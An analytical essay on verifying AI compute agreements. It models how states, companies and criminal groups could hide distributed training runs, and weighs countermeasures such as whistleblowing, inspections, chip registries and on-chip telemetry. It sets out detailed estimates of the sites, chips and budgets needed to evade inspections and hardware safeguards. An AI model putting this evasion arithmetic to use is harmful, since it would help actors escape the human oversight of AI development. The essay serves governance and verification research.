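The model fits this history only if q was very small. If Biopreparat had an average of 25,000 staff over those 15 years, a q of 0.1% would predict about 375 exposures. Grimes's lowest rate would predict one or two, which is close to what happened. Many employees probably did not know the purpose of their work, but even if only 1,000 did, one exposure in 15 years implies a q below 0.01%.

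Weak scrutiny also helped keep the Soviet programme hidden. Davis writes that Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. Even after anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Exposure did not end the programme at once. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat's sites in January 1991, but their governments were still confronting Russia about offensive work in 1993.

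Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz stayed secret for a much shorter time. Construction began around 2000, and an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the plant's existence in August 2002. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. How the group learned of the plant is disputed, and its source may have been a foreign intelligence service rather than a member of staff. It is also uncertain how many people knew the plant's purpose. If 500 people knew and one of them exposed it within two years, the implied q would be about 0.1%.

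The two programmes differed in cover as well as in staff. Biopreparat's buildings could pass for pharmaceutical plants, while Natanz was a new site with large underground halls whose only obvious civilian use was the one Iran was hiding. A secret training run in a working commercial data centre would be more like Biopreparat, since the building, the power supply and most of the staff would already have an innocent explanation.

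### Countermeasures against private and state evaders

Rahman rates six countermeasures to hidden distributed training, using his own qualitative judgement of how well each would work if a government adopted it.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
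| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends all but the last two. The ratings form a two-tier scale, divided by whether the evader is a state. The two ratings differ most for whistleblower programmes, because a government can offer its own residents rewards and legal protection but has difficulty reaching people inside another state's secret project. Memory limits and inspections get the same rating in both columns.

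The non-state tier covers very different actors. Ansari's separation of commercial companies from other well-resourced groups seems useful because a company has to answer to courts, while a criminal gang can threaten its members. The distinction is not clean, though, since of the four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who received death threats, three worked for private companies.

Inspections need good information to work against anyone. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. If inspectors chose 18 of Parshall's 235,000 candidate sites at random each year, they would have only about a 4% chance of finding any of 298 hidden nodes within two years. A tip from an insider or a suspicious purchase would greatly improve those odds, and Rahman notes that evidence from one node could lead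 inspectors to the rest.

The memory limit is meant to make other countermeasures more effective. A site's memory restricts the size of the model it can train, but the draft treaty's original limit on computing speed did not cap memory. For instance, 50 A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory.

Rahman estimates that the 1,280-gigabyte limit reduces the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader could train a smaller model on more data than is efficient, or split a larger one between sites, which also loses efficiency. He calculates that the evader would need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality. In an earlier summary, MIRI said the cost would nearly double, while Rahman later estimated an increase of roughly 50%.

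The memory limit's effect on the number of sites depends heavily on the size of the run and the speed of the links. Parshall finds that with 1-gigabit links, the limit raises the number of 16-chip sites from 13 to 15 for 10^25 FLOP, and from 131 to 298 for 10^26. Where Rahman's fivefold increase applies, it could matter more than the extra cost. If staff rose in proportion, from 100 to 500, the chance of exposure over two years at a q of 0.1% would rise from 18% to 63%. The actual increase would be smaller because the team designing the model would not need to grow fivefold.

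In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a broader system for checking that states keep to an AI agreement. Drawing on 18 expert interviews and earlier research, they describe six layers, each of which they think could eventually verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
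| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides check data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements match declared work | Needs new sensors and trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Accomplices may lie successfully |
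| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. The chip features, taps and sensors would give the most direct evidence of what chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around them until the technology improves. They consider the three layers that rely on people much closer to being ready.

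This leaves a gap in defences against states. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are among the measures available soonest, but Rahman considers whistleblower programmes weak against a state, and interviews depend on the same staff. National intelligence agencies would have to do much of the detection. Scher and colleagues accept this in their draft treaty, under which the monitoring body would rely mainly on member states for key intelligence. Countries without large intelligence services would have to trust those that have them.

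The six layers also cover only part of the problem. Baker and colleagues designed them for operations that use thousands of chips over several months, but Rahman's cheapest network for breaking the draft treaty's limit has only 32.

### Why a larger operation is easier to expose

On RAND's scale, more people make an attacker more capable. If teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 people (the sizes at OC3, OC4 and OC5) each ran a hidden training operation for two years with a q of 0.1%, their chances of exposure would be about 2%, 18% and 86%. The largest team would need a q of 0.01% to have the same chance of exposure as the team of 100.

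Large hacking agencies also risk leaks, as when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed PRISM. But RAND's levels measure what an operation can do to a target, and a team of 1,000 can do at least as much as a team of 100, even if it is more likely to leak. In a hidden training run, however, a leak can stop the work before the model is finished.

Finishing sooner does not necessarily make a training run easier to hide. An evader that wants to halve the length of a run needs at least twice as many chips. If it also needs twice as many staff, then staff multiplied by time (nT) stays the same, and so does the chance that someone talks, but the purchases and power use become more conspicuous. Rahman expects these pressures to conflict, and thinks some evaders would accept a long run to keep the operation small.

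Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces, and they consider hidden sites the hardest part of an AI agreement to police as thresholds fall. But a small operation limits the evader to a smaller model, unless it adds more sites, which gives inspectors more chances to find one.

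## Whether evaders can be ranked on a single scale

RAND can rank attackers on a single scale because it defines each level as including everything the levels below it can do. A similar scale for people who hide compute would fail for several kinds of actor that an overseer would have to plan for, because an actor with more money doesn't always have more chips or stay hidden as well as one with less. The order of evaders can therefore depend on whether the overseer ranks them by money, chips or ability to stay hidden.

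### Actors who are strong in one way and weak in another

An overseer can describe an evader with a three-part profile: the money it can spend, the chips it has or can get, and how well it hides. STIX and the Sandia matrix already record some attributes of attackers separately, but neither has a measure for chips.

A frontier AI laboratory has plenty of money and chips, but its facilities are hard to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the facilities that house about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, the kind that frontier laboratories use. A laboratory could not conceal the existence of its main clusters, though it might hide a small job among its ordinary work.

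A state under export controls has the opposite problem. It may be able to hide chips, but the controls are meant to keep it from getting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips each, if it already had the chips. Epoch AI attributes only about 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to China, but that is still more than enough for a training run above California's threshold. A smaller country under the same controls would be a clearer example of an actor with good cover and hardly any chips.

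A crime syndicate may have money and years of practice at keeping secrets. But it probably employs nobody who has trained a large model, and it has no regular supplier of advanced chips. Even with its money, it could not quickly hire engineers with model-training experience, because they already have well-paid legal work.

RAND's premise is more plausible for hackers than for evaders because a strong attacker can usually do what a weak one does. A state agency, for example, can send the same phishing email as an amateur. A rich evader can likewise spend as little as a poor one, but it may not be able to match the poor one's obscurity. A company known to own a million chips cannot become unknown by using only 50 of them.

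### What a partial order can settle

Suppose an overseer scores five actors from 1 to 5 on each part of the profile, with 5 as the strongest. These scores are invented for illustration.

| Actor | Money | Chips | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State under export controls | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AI company | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Covert start-up | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Crime syndicate | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Amateur | 1 | 1 | 1 |

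A partial order ranks one actor above another only if the first scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. By this test, the state outranks both the start-up and the syndicate, and every other actor outranks the amateur. The AI company and the start-up cannot be ranked against each other, because the company has more money and chips but the start-up is better hidden.

These comparisons still rule out all but eight of the 120 ways to order the five actors. The amateur comes last in all eight, but the AI company can come anywhere from first to fourth. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that the same partial order can be compatible with many fuller ones.

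Some researchers prefer to leave the order partial. They draw it as a Hasse diagram, which places each item above those it outranks and joins them with lines. The survey *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024) lists as an advantage that nobody has to choose weights or invent an index. The heights in the diagram also give a rough ranking with ties. Here, the amateur would be at the bottom, the state at the top and the other three in between. But the AI company would then be lower than the state even though neither outranks the other, so reading the heights as ranks would lead to a false conclusion.

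A Hasse diagram is enough for an overseer to understand the possible evaders, but not to decide whether to send their only inspection team to the company or have it look for the start-up, because the partial order doesn't rank one above the other.

### How the scoring rule decides the ranking

To get a single ranking, the overseer has to combine the three scores into one. It could, for example, add them, take their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) or take the lowest.

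| Actor | Sum | Geometric mean | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State under export controls | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| AI company | 9 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Covert start-up | 7 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Crime syndicate | 7 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Amateur | 3 | 1.0 | 1 |

The same actors rank differently depending on how their scores are combined. When the scores are added up, the AI company ranks above the start-up, 9 to 7. When each actor is ranked by its weakest score, the start-up ranks above the company, 2 to 1, and the company ties with the amateur.

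The geometric mean ranks the company slightly above the start-up, but only because the scores start at 1. If the overseer numbered the same five levels from 0 to 4, the company's profile would be (3, 3, 0) and the start-up's (1, 1, 2). The company's geometric mean would fall to zero, and the start-up would rank higher. The numbers only label the levels, so neither numbering is more correct.

Adding the scores gives each measure the same weight, which is a less obvious choice. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out, in its advice on building country rankings, that equal weights are still weights. If concealment counted for more than half of the total, the start-up would rank above the company.

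The handbook tests several ways of setting weights on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Korea ranked fifth with equal weights but second with weights based on comparing the indicators in pairs, a method that gave more than 20% each to technology exports and university education. Finland ranked first under every method. Weighting matters most for countries whose scores are uneven across indicators, and evaders' scores are likely to be very uneven.

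The United Nations faced a similar choice with its Human Development Index, which combines measures of health, education and income. Until 2010 it used their arithmetic mean. It then switched to the geometric mean because, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains, the old formula treated the three as perfect substitutes. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, applied both formulas to the same data. The switch alone substantially lowered the scores of countries near the bottom, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

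The OECD handbook recommends a different approach when a surplus on one measure should not make up for a deficit on another, using the order of the scores but not their size. One version compares actors in pairs and counts the measures on which each is ahead. The AI company would rank above the start-up, by two measures to one. Ranking them by their weakest score gives the opposite result, although both rules stop money from making up for poor concealment.

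Comparing actors in pairs and ranking the one that scores higher on more measures first can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three actors score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) on money, chips and concealment. The second beats the first on chips and concealment, the third beats the second on money and concealment, and the first beats the third on money and chips. Each actor beats one of the others and loses to the other, so an overseer would need another rule to rank them.

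### Which rule suits evasion

Adding up an evader's scores for money, chips and concealment is hard to defend for hidden training, because it implies that enough money could make up for having no chips at all. Using the lowest of the three scores is more accurate, because a run fails if the evader cannot pay for it, cannot get the chips or cannot keep it hidden.

But this rule ignores what an actor can do about its weakness. A rich actor can partly make up for a lack of chips by buying them, if suppliers are willing to sell. At Rahman's prices, an actor with no chips could reach 10^25 FLOP by buying 544 of them for $30.7 million. An actor can also buy some concealment by paying for many small sites instead of one large one.

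The more chips an evader has, the harder they are to hide. The AI company's score of 1 is for trying to hide its whole fleet, and the company would do much better if it tried to hide only 32 chips. The start-up's score of 3 would fall as the start-up grew. Concealment also depends on the size of each site. Parshall estimates that with fast links, two sites of 128 chips would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The accompanying inspection figures imply that only about 21,000 places in the United States could hide a site of that size, compared with 235,000 for a site of 16 chips.

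An overseer therefore cannot score an actor's concealment without knowing what the actor is trying to hide. Overseers would do better to compare what each actor could achieve if it could spend its money and choose the size of its operation.

### The largest run an actor could hide

One measure that does this is the largest training run that an actor could finish within its money, its chip supply and its tolerance for detection. If all three limits apply to the same kind of network, the largest run is

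R = min(C_money, C_chips, C_concealment),

where each C is the largest run that one limit would allow on its own. This is the weakest-score rule again, but it compares amounts of compute instead of arbitrary scores, and it takes into account that money buys chips.

Consider an actor with $100 million and two years that can obtain only 500 chips and is unwilling to run more than ten sites. Each site has 16 GH200 chips with the slow links that Rahman assumes.

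| Limit applied alone | Sites | Chips | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 101 | 1,616 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 500 chips | 31 | 496 | About 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ten sites | 10 | 160 | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP |

The first row is Rahman's network for a run the size of GPT-4, which costs $91.3 million. The other two rows interpolate between the networks he simulated. The actor has 500 chips, just short of the 544 it would need for 10^25 FLOP. The ten-site limit constrains it most, so its largest hidden run is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the draft treaty's limit but is below the EU threshold.

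The limit of ten sites can come from the actor's tolerance for detection. If inspectors visit k of N possible hiding places at random, and always recognise a hidden site, the chance that they find at least one of s sites is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^s.

With Parshall's 235,000 hiding places and about 1,230 inspections a year, an actor running ten sites has a 10% chance of having at least one discovered over two years. Under the rule that compares gains with penalties, it would stop at ten sites if the penalty for discovery were nine times the gain it hoped for. If the penalty only equaled that gain, it would accept a 50% chance of discovery and could run up to 65 sites. The supply of 500 chips would then be the tightest limit.

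Hardware for ten sites costs about $9 million, so the cautious actor would leave most of its $100 million unspent. A bolder actor with $10 million could afford 11 sites. If it could get the 176 chips, it would reach about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and rank slightly higher. A scale based on budgets would put the two actors far apart.

The measure does not fully capture how good the resulting model would be. After Rahman's adjustment for training small models on too much data, the $91.3 million network of 101 sites is equivalent to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while ten sites would be equivalent to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The adjustment reduces the larger network's advantage from fivefold to twofold.

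The formula can also give too high a figure if a different kind of network is best under each limit. Rahman's cheapest way to match Llama 3.1-405B uses 31,250 old A100s, which would suit an actor short of money but not one short of chips or sites. The overseer would then have to find the largest network that meets all three limits, which might be smaller than any of the three separate results.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a similar idea to assess policies. They define an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold, or equivalent measure, at which a policy stops working, and they check detection methods against sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. The cooling equipment at a site of 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out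 even one of 10,000 to 100,000. An overseer could likewise describe an actor's ability to conceal compute by the largest site the actor could keep hidden, which would be more informative than a score from 1 to 5.

### What happens when the oversight changes

Evaders' positions on a single scale would shift whenever the overseer changed its methods. If the government halved its inspections to about 615 a year, the cautious actor could run 20 sites at the same risk and reach about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, while its rival with $10 million could still afford only 11 sites. The two would swap places, although neither had gained any money, chips or skill.

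A change in the rules could have a similar effect. The example uses the draft treaty's original limit on unregistered clusters. Under the revised memory limit, the actor would have to replace its GH200s, and its ten sites would probably produce less compute. A ranking based on the largest hidden run therefore seems to depend on the overseer as much as on the evader.

One reply is that RAND also cannot say what an attacker could achieve without knowing the target's defences. RAND keeps an operation's capacity separate from its feasibility scores, which assume a weakly defended target, and warns that some of those scores could change substantially. An overseer could likewise record an actor's profile first, then estimate the largest run the actor could hide under a stated set of rules and inspections.

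Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present their framework as answering a conditional question, for which the developer supplies the insight and the attacker's level. The equivalent question for compute would be how large a run a particular actor could hide under a particular system of oversight. This dependence on oversight is useful because the overseer can repeat the calculation for a policy it has not yet adopted and see which actors that policy would constrain.

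This reply only partly works, however. RAND can rank operations before specifying a defender because its definitions already put them in order. The evader profiles give only a partial order, and a full ranking requires specifying the oversight. Two agencies that assumed different oversight could rank the same profiles differently without either making a mistake, so an agency that published a level would have to state what oversight it had assumed.

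### The case for a crude single scale

RAND acknowledges that its scale is a simplification. Developers who want to tighten security as their models improve need a series of steps, which a profile with many parts does not provide.

General cyber security frameworks have moved from preset levels to letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND warned that organisations could then reach wildly different conclusions about what they needed to withstand the same attacker. It considered this acceptable when a company's own profits were at stake, but not when its security affected the public. The same problem could arise under a treaty if each government chose how to weight the factors, since it could favour those that made its rivals look most dangerous.

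A single figure is also easier to communicate. The OECD considers composite indexes much easier to interpret than separate indicators, but warns that people often misread them because they cannot see how they were made. Its handbook argues that the lack of an objective way to set weights is not in itself a reason to reject an index, provided the whole process is transparent. By that standard, an overseer could publish a crude scale if it also published the rule and the profiles behind it.

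Ranking evaders on a single scale does the least harm at the extremes. An amateur is weak on all three measures, while a state with its own chip industry and a large intelligence service is strong on all three, so any reasonable rule would put them at opposite ends. For evaders in between, the choice of rule can lead inspectors to focus on the wrong ones. An overseer that relied on the sum of the scores would concentrate on the AI company, which it can already see, and neglect the start-up. One that relied on the weakest score would treat a company with thousands of chips as no more of a threat than an amateur.

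Broad bands based on the largest hidden run would avoid some of these errors. The actor with $100 million falls between the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP and the EU Act's limit of 10^25. It would stay in that band if its links were ten times as fast, because its ten sites would then reach about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also stay there if it kept the slow links but accepted a 50% chance of discovery, because it would run out of chips at about 9 × 10^24. It would move up a band if it had the faster links and also accepted the higher risk.

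The overseer could add the actor's tightest limit to the label, for example "10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, limited by sites". More inspections would reduce the largest run this actor could hide, but cutting its supply from 500 chips to 200 would not, because it plans to use only 160. Restricting supply would work better than inspections against an actor in the same band that was short of chips.

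## Where hacking skill matters and where chips and logistics do

The largest run that an actor could hide depends on its money, its chip supply and its tolerance for detection. Hacking skill does not appear in that calculation, which suggests an argument against using cyber tiers to rank evaders at all:

1. Cyber tiers rank actors by their ability to defeat the protections on computer systems.
2. Hiding a training run mainly takes chips, electricity, sites, staff and cover.
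3. An actor's cyber tier therefore reveals little about its ability to hide a training run.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if actors who are good at hacking are no more likely than others to have chips and cover. Measures of two different things can predict each other, as height predicts weight. If the states with the best hackers also had the most chips, an overseer could use the cyber tiers as a rough guide to evaders.

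### What the cyber tiers already count

Both scales measure resources as well as hacking skill. RAND's levels include staff, time and budget, and at OC4 and OC5 they also include state resources such as legal cover, which a secret laboratory would need as much as a hacking team does. The Defense Science Board describes its hierarchy as organised by "level of skills and breadth of available resources". Tier VI differs from Tier V in having the funding, people and equipment to run many operations at once.

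Project Gunman, the Soviet bugging of typewriters at American diplomatic missions, depended on logistics as well as engineering. A state that could plant the bugs and keep them secret for years could probably also guard a hidden data centre and keep its staff quiet.

Both scales count resources that suit theft and sabotage, and neither counts chips. OC4's 100 people are experts in fields such as cyber security and human intelligence gathering. None of them needs to know how to train a large model, and few people do.

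The budgets are also hard to compare because the cost of a hidden run depends on the speed of the internet links between its sites. OC4's $10 million is about a third of the $30.7 million that Rahman estimates for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. The same run would need 23 sites and cost $18.6 million with links of 300 megabits per second, or 38 sites and $34.3 million at the average speed of Chinese broadband.

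The two figures also cover different things. RAND's budget leaves out earlier spending on tools and training, while Rahman's price includes all the hardware but no staff. It may be fairer to compare Rahman's price with a state's total spending on hacking. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea invests $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations, which is 13 to 26 times the price of the 10^25 run. A state with that budget could afford the run if someone would sell it the chips.

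A high cyber tier is some evidence that an attacker has money and cover, but not that it has compute. The premise that tiers measure only the ability to defeat protections is therefore too strong.

### Safeguards built into chips

How much hacking skill an evader needs depends on how the overseer looks for hidden training. Satellite images and sales records can expose a site or a purchase, and an evader counters them by disguising the site or purchase. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, by contrast, are features built into a chip that let an overseer check or limit the chip's location or use.

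Rahman describes two proposals. In location verification, a chip exchanges coded messages with servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. In offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a temporary licence, which an authority has to renew. Ansari discusses a third idea, on-chip metering, in which the chip counts the operations it performs.

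An evader whose chips had these features would have to defeat them or find other chips. Defeating them is a security problem, so the evader's attacker tier directly affects its chances of doing so.

The difficulty also depends on who controls the machine. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes a cloud tenant from a hardware operator. The tenant rents time on someone else's chips and controls only its own programs. The operator owns or runs the hardware and controls all the software on it.

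Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier, a program that detects whether a chip is training a model or doing something else. It takes nine readings every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and has no access to the code, the data or the model's weights. Power draw helps identify training because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as ordinary use. The extra computation goes to updating the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing an output. Across nine types of Nvidia chip, the classifier was 98.2% accurate.

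When the suspect is a tenant, the cloud provider can take the readings itself. A tenant who tried to falsify them would be attacking the provider's system, and RAND designed its levels to rank such attackers. When the suspect is an operator, the readings come from a machine the suspect controls. Rahman and Tajdari's result then depends on three hardware guarantees: the owner cannot alter the readings, the chip signs them so that nobody can substitute others, and the monitoring software can prove that it is genuine. Ansari judges that this last kind of proof still needs research and development to meet the standard that governance would require.

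RAND's levels would need some adjustment for operators. Most attackers on its scale start without access to the target, and part of their skill lies in getting it. A company that owns its chips has physical access from the start and can take as long as it likes. Even if its staff have only OC2 skills, it has an advantage over an OC2 thief, so an overseer who reused RAND's feasibility scores unchanged would underestimate it.

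Ansari's three adversary tiers fit better because they assume that the adversary has the chip. Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and chips such as the H100 already have some defences against this. Well-resourced non-state groups could also attack selected chips physically. States with specialised laboratories could do much more to an individual chip, but Ansari considers it implausible that even they would do this to thousands. The more serious danger is that a state compromises a whole production run during design or manufacture. The Defense Science Board puts this kind of attack in Tier V, so that tier applies to governance hardware almost unchanged.

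The cost of attacking chips one at a time gives more protection to thresholds that take more chips to reach. Suppose defeating the safeguards on each chip costs $20,000, an invented figure. Attacking all 32 chips in Rahman's cheapest network for breaking the draft treaty's limit would cost $640,000. The cost would be about $11 million for the 544 chips in the 10^25 run and about $1.5 billion for the 75,296 chips in the 10^26 run. A flaw shared by every chip of the same model would remove this protection, because finding it would cost the same however many chips the evader owned.

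Ansari concludes that safeguards need not be impossible to defeat. For companies and non-state groups, defeating them only has to cost more than complying. For states, the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find.

Hacking skill can also be useful against the overseer. Rahman and Tajdari describe a disaster scenario in which a developer infiltrates the regulator and steals its classifier. A chip registry or inspection schedule might be equally valuable to an evader. A capable intelligence service would threaten these systems even if it owned no AI chips, because it could steal the information for someone who did.

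The table summarises how far an attacker's rank would help an overseer under different kinds of oversight.

| What the overseer relies on | What an evader mainly needs | Whether a cyber tier is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | Willingness to conceal a run | No |
| Satellite images and power records | Inconspicuous sites and cover | Only as evidence of state resources |
| Chip sales records | A supply of untracked chips | Only as evidence of state resources |
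| Monitoring by cloud providers | Skill against the provider's systems | Yes |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Skill against the chip | Yes, after allowing for the owner's access |

The laws in force in Europe and California rely on developers' reports, so hacking skill currently matters very little. That could change slowly. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Until then, an evader could use older chips that lack them.

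### Stealing or copying a model

An actor that wants a powerful model can steal the weights of an existing one instead of training its own, and RAND wrote its levels to rank attackers who try to do this. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run the model. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, an OC2 attacker's whole budget of $10,000 would pay for two billion tokens.

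Stealing a model can defeat the purpose of the rules, although it is not evasion in the strict sense. The thief gets a model that regulators wanted to supervise without doing a training run that a search for hidden data centres could find.

Adapting a stolen model also takes little compute. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty would ban further training. The treaty would still require inspectors' approval above 10^22 FLOP, but fine-tuning on this scale is much harder to notice than the original training.

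Hacking skill is a better substitute for compute under today's laws than it would be under a treaty that imposed a worldwide ban. The European and Californian laws allow companies to train models of any size if they meet their obligations, so thieves will keep having newer models to steal. Under a ban, thieves could take only models that already existed or that somebody else had trained in secret. To get anything more advanced, they would need their own chips.

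Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a partial substitute. RAND includes it among its 38 attack vectors. In February, *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Hultquist, 2026) introduced a Google report on AI threats that had distillation as a main subject. According to Ansari, distillation can produce a comparably able model with much less compute, possibly below the legal thresholds. But an actor using it still needs chips and engineers, and may not need to break into anything, since many developers sell access to their models' outputs. A strong hacking team without chips would therefore gain more from stealing weights than from distillation.

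An overseer should therefore give hacking skill considerable weight when judging which actors might soon have a dangerous model, but much less when judging who might be hiding a large training run.

### North Korea and a state with the opposite strengths

North Korea shows that a country can have skilled hackers without having much compute. Computer theft was already central to its foreign revenue by 2017, according to 38 North's *From Digital Kleptocracy to Rogue Crypto-Superpower* (2026), and its hackers then turned to cryptocurrency exchanges, many of them poorly secured. The March 2026 US intelligence threat assessment, quoted in NK Insider's *North Korea’s new cybercriminals*, calls the country's cyber programme "sophisticated and agile".

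The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 to North Korea. In 2026, hackers linked to North Korea took $6.36 billion from another exchange, Binance. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) reports that this equals 22% of the country's 2025 GDP. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the total for 2026 at $7.4 billion, more than in the previous nine years combined.

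Stolen cryptocurrency is worth less to the thief than its market price, because laundering costs money and exchanges freeze some of the stolen funds. Even so, 2% of the Bybit theft would cover Rahman's cost figure of $30.7 million for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, and about 60% of the Binance theft would cover the $3.8 billion for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

North Korea does not seem to have turned this money into compute. Sanctions limit its ability to build data centres by blocking sales of IT equipment to the country (DatacenterDynamics, *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers*). In July, the human rights foundation HRF (2026) described a report that North Korea may have improved its AI for surveillance, even though it apparently cannot acquire advanced chips.

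North Korea's isolation hinders its hackers less than it would hinder a data centre. *Hidden Enablers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies Shenyang and other cities in north-eastern China as major hubs for these hackers, and notes that Russia supplies North Korea with internet access. A hacker needs a computer and a connection, and can move to another city if the host government objects, whereas a cluster of chips needs a building and a steady power supply for months.

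North Korea is capable at logistics. Its sanctions evasion has helped it build nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, 2025) maps the network behind that evasion, drawing on 12 years of reports by a United Nations panel. In the three-part profile of money, chips and concealment, North Korea would probably score well on everything except chips.

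The shortage may also be easy to end. North Korea has not agreed to any limit on training, so it would not need to split a run across small sites. At Rahman's prices, a cluster capable of 10^25 FLOP in two years would have about 200 H100s. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, these would fit into two shipping containers. An outside observer might not notice if the country had already obtained them, so its apparent inability to buy chips is only moderate evidence that it has none. Clusters for runs above 10^26 FLOP would need thousands of chips, which its suppliers would find harder to provide.

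A hypothetical wealthy state with the opposite strengths might have 20,000 H100s in a commercial data centre but no experienced hacking agency, with its best operations at OC2. At half their rated speed, its chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and 10^26 in less than four months. The overseer would probably know about the chips, since the state bought them openly, but might not know what they were computing. This state would be in a far lower cyber tier than North Korea, even though it could start a prohibited run immediately and North Korea probably could not.

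Hacking skill and access to compute may still be linked despite these examples. The Defense Science Board named the United States, China and Russia as states with Tier V and VI capabilities, and the United States and China also have more than enough chips for a run above every threshold in force. But there is reason to expect the link to fail for countries like North Korea. Sanctions can reduce a country's access to compute while raising its cyber tier, because they cut it off from chip suppliers and also from ordinary trade, which gives it a motive to develop hackers who can steal money.

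If every chip in the wealthy state's data centre had a reliable hardware-enabled mechanism, the state would need hacking skills to evade oversight. North Korea may have those skills, but it would still need chips. An overseer who ranked the two states separately would overlook what they could do together.

### Cheaper hacking and scarce chips

AI is making hacking skill easier to acquire. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the American consultancy Booz Allen, reports that a leading AI model can carry out every stage of a cyber operation on its own and, in limited cases, create new offensive capabilities during the operation. Other models are nearly as capable, and many can already find vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and gain access to a system. The software that connects a model to tools and memory can greatly increase what the model achieves.

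Attack tools had already made hacking easier before AI. In 2013 the Defense Science Board observed that toolkits costing between $40 and $4,000 let almost anyone exploit a known vulnerability that the victim had not fixed. AI extends this to vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, which blurs the Board's tiers. An amateur who asks a model to find and exploit a new vulnerability relies on others for malicious code, as in Tier I, but also exploits an unknown vulnerability, as in Tier III.

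RAND's scale works better for amateurs who use AI because it compares an operation with what a benchmark team could do. If an amateur with an AI model can match ten professionals, the operation belongs in OC3, even if it cost very little. AI can therefore move many actors into higher tiers without any change to the definitions.

AI will improve some of the things that determine an attacker's rank more than others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have limited most publicly known cyber activity to tactical uses, and expects AI to change them to different degrees. A model can supply technical skill, but not legal cover or access that a state has built up over decades. AI may therefore add new actors to the lower levels of RAND's scale faster than to the highest.

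Chips are becoming cheaper too, but more slowly and predictably. At the rate Rahman uses, the price of a given amount of computing power halves about every 2.2 years. The cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year, so an actor with a fixed budget can afford a smaller share of a frontier run every year.

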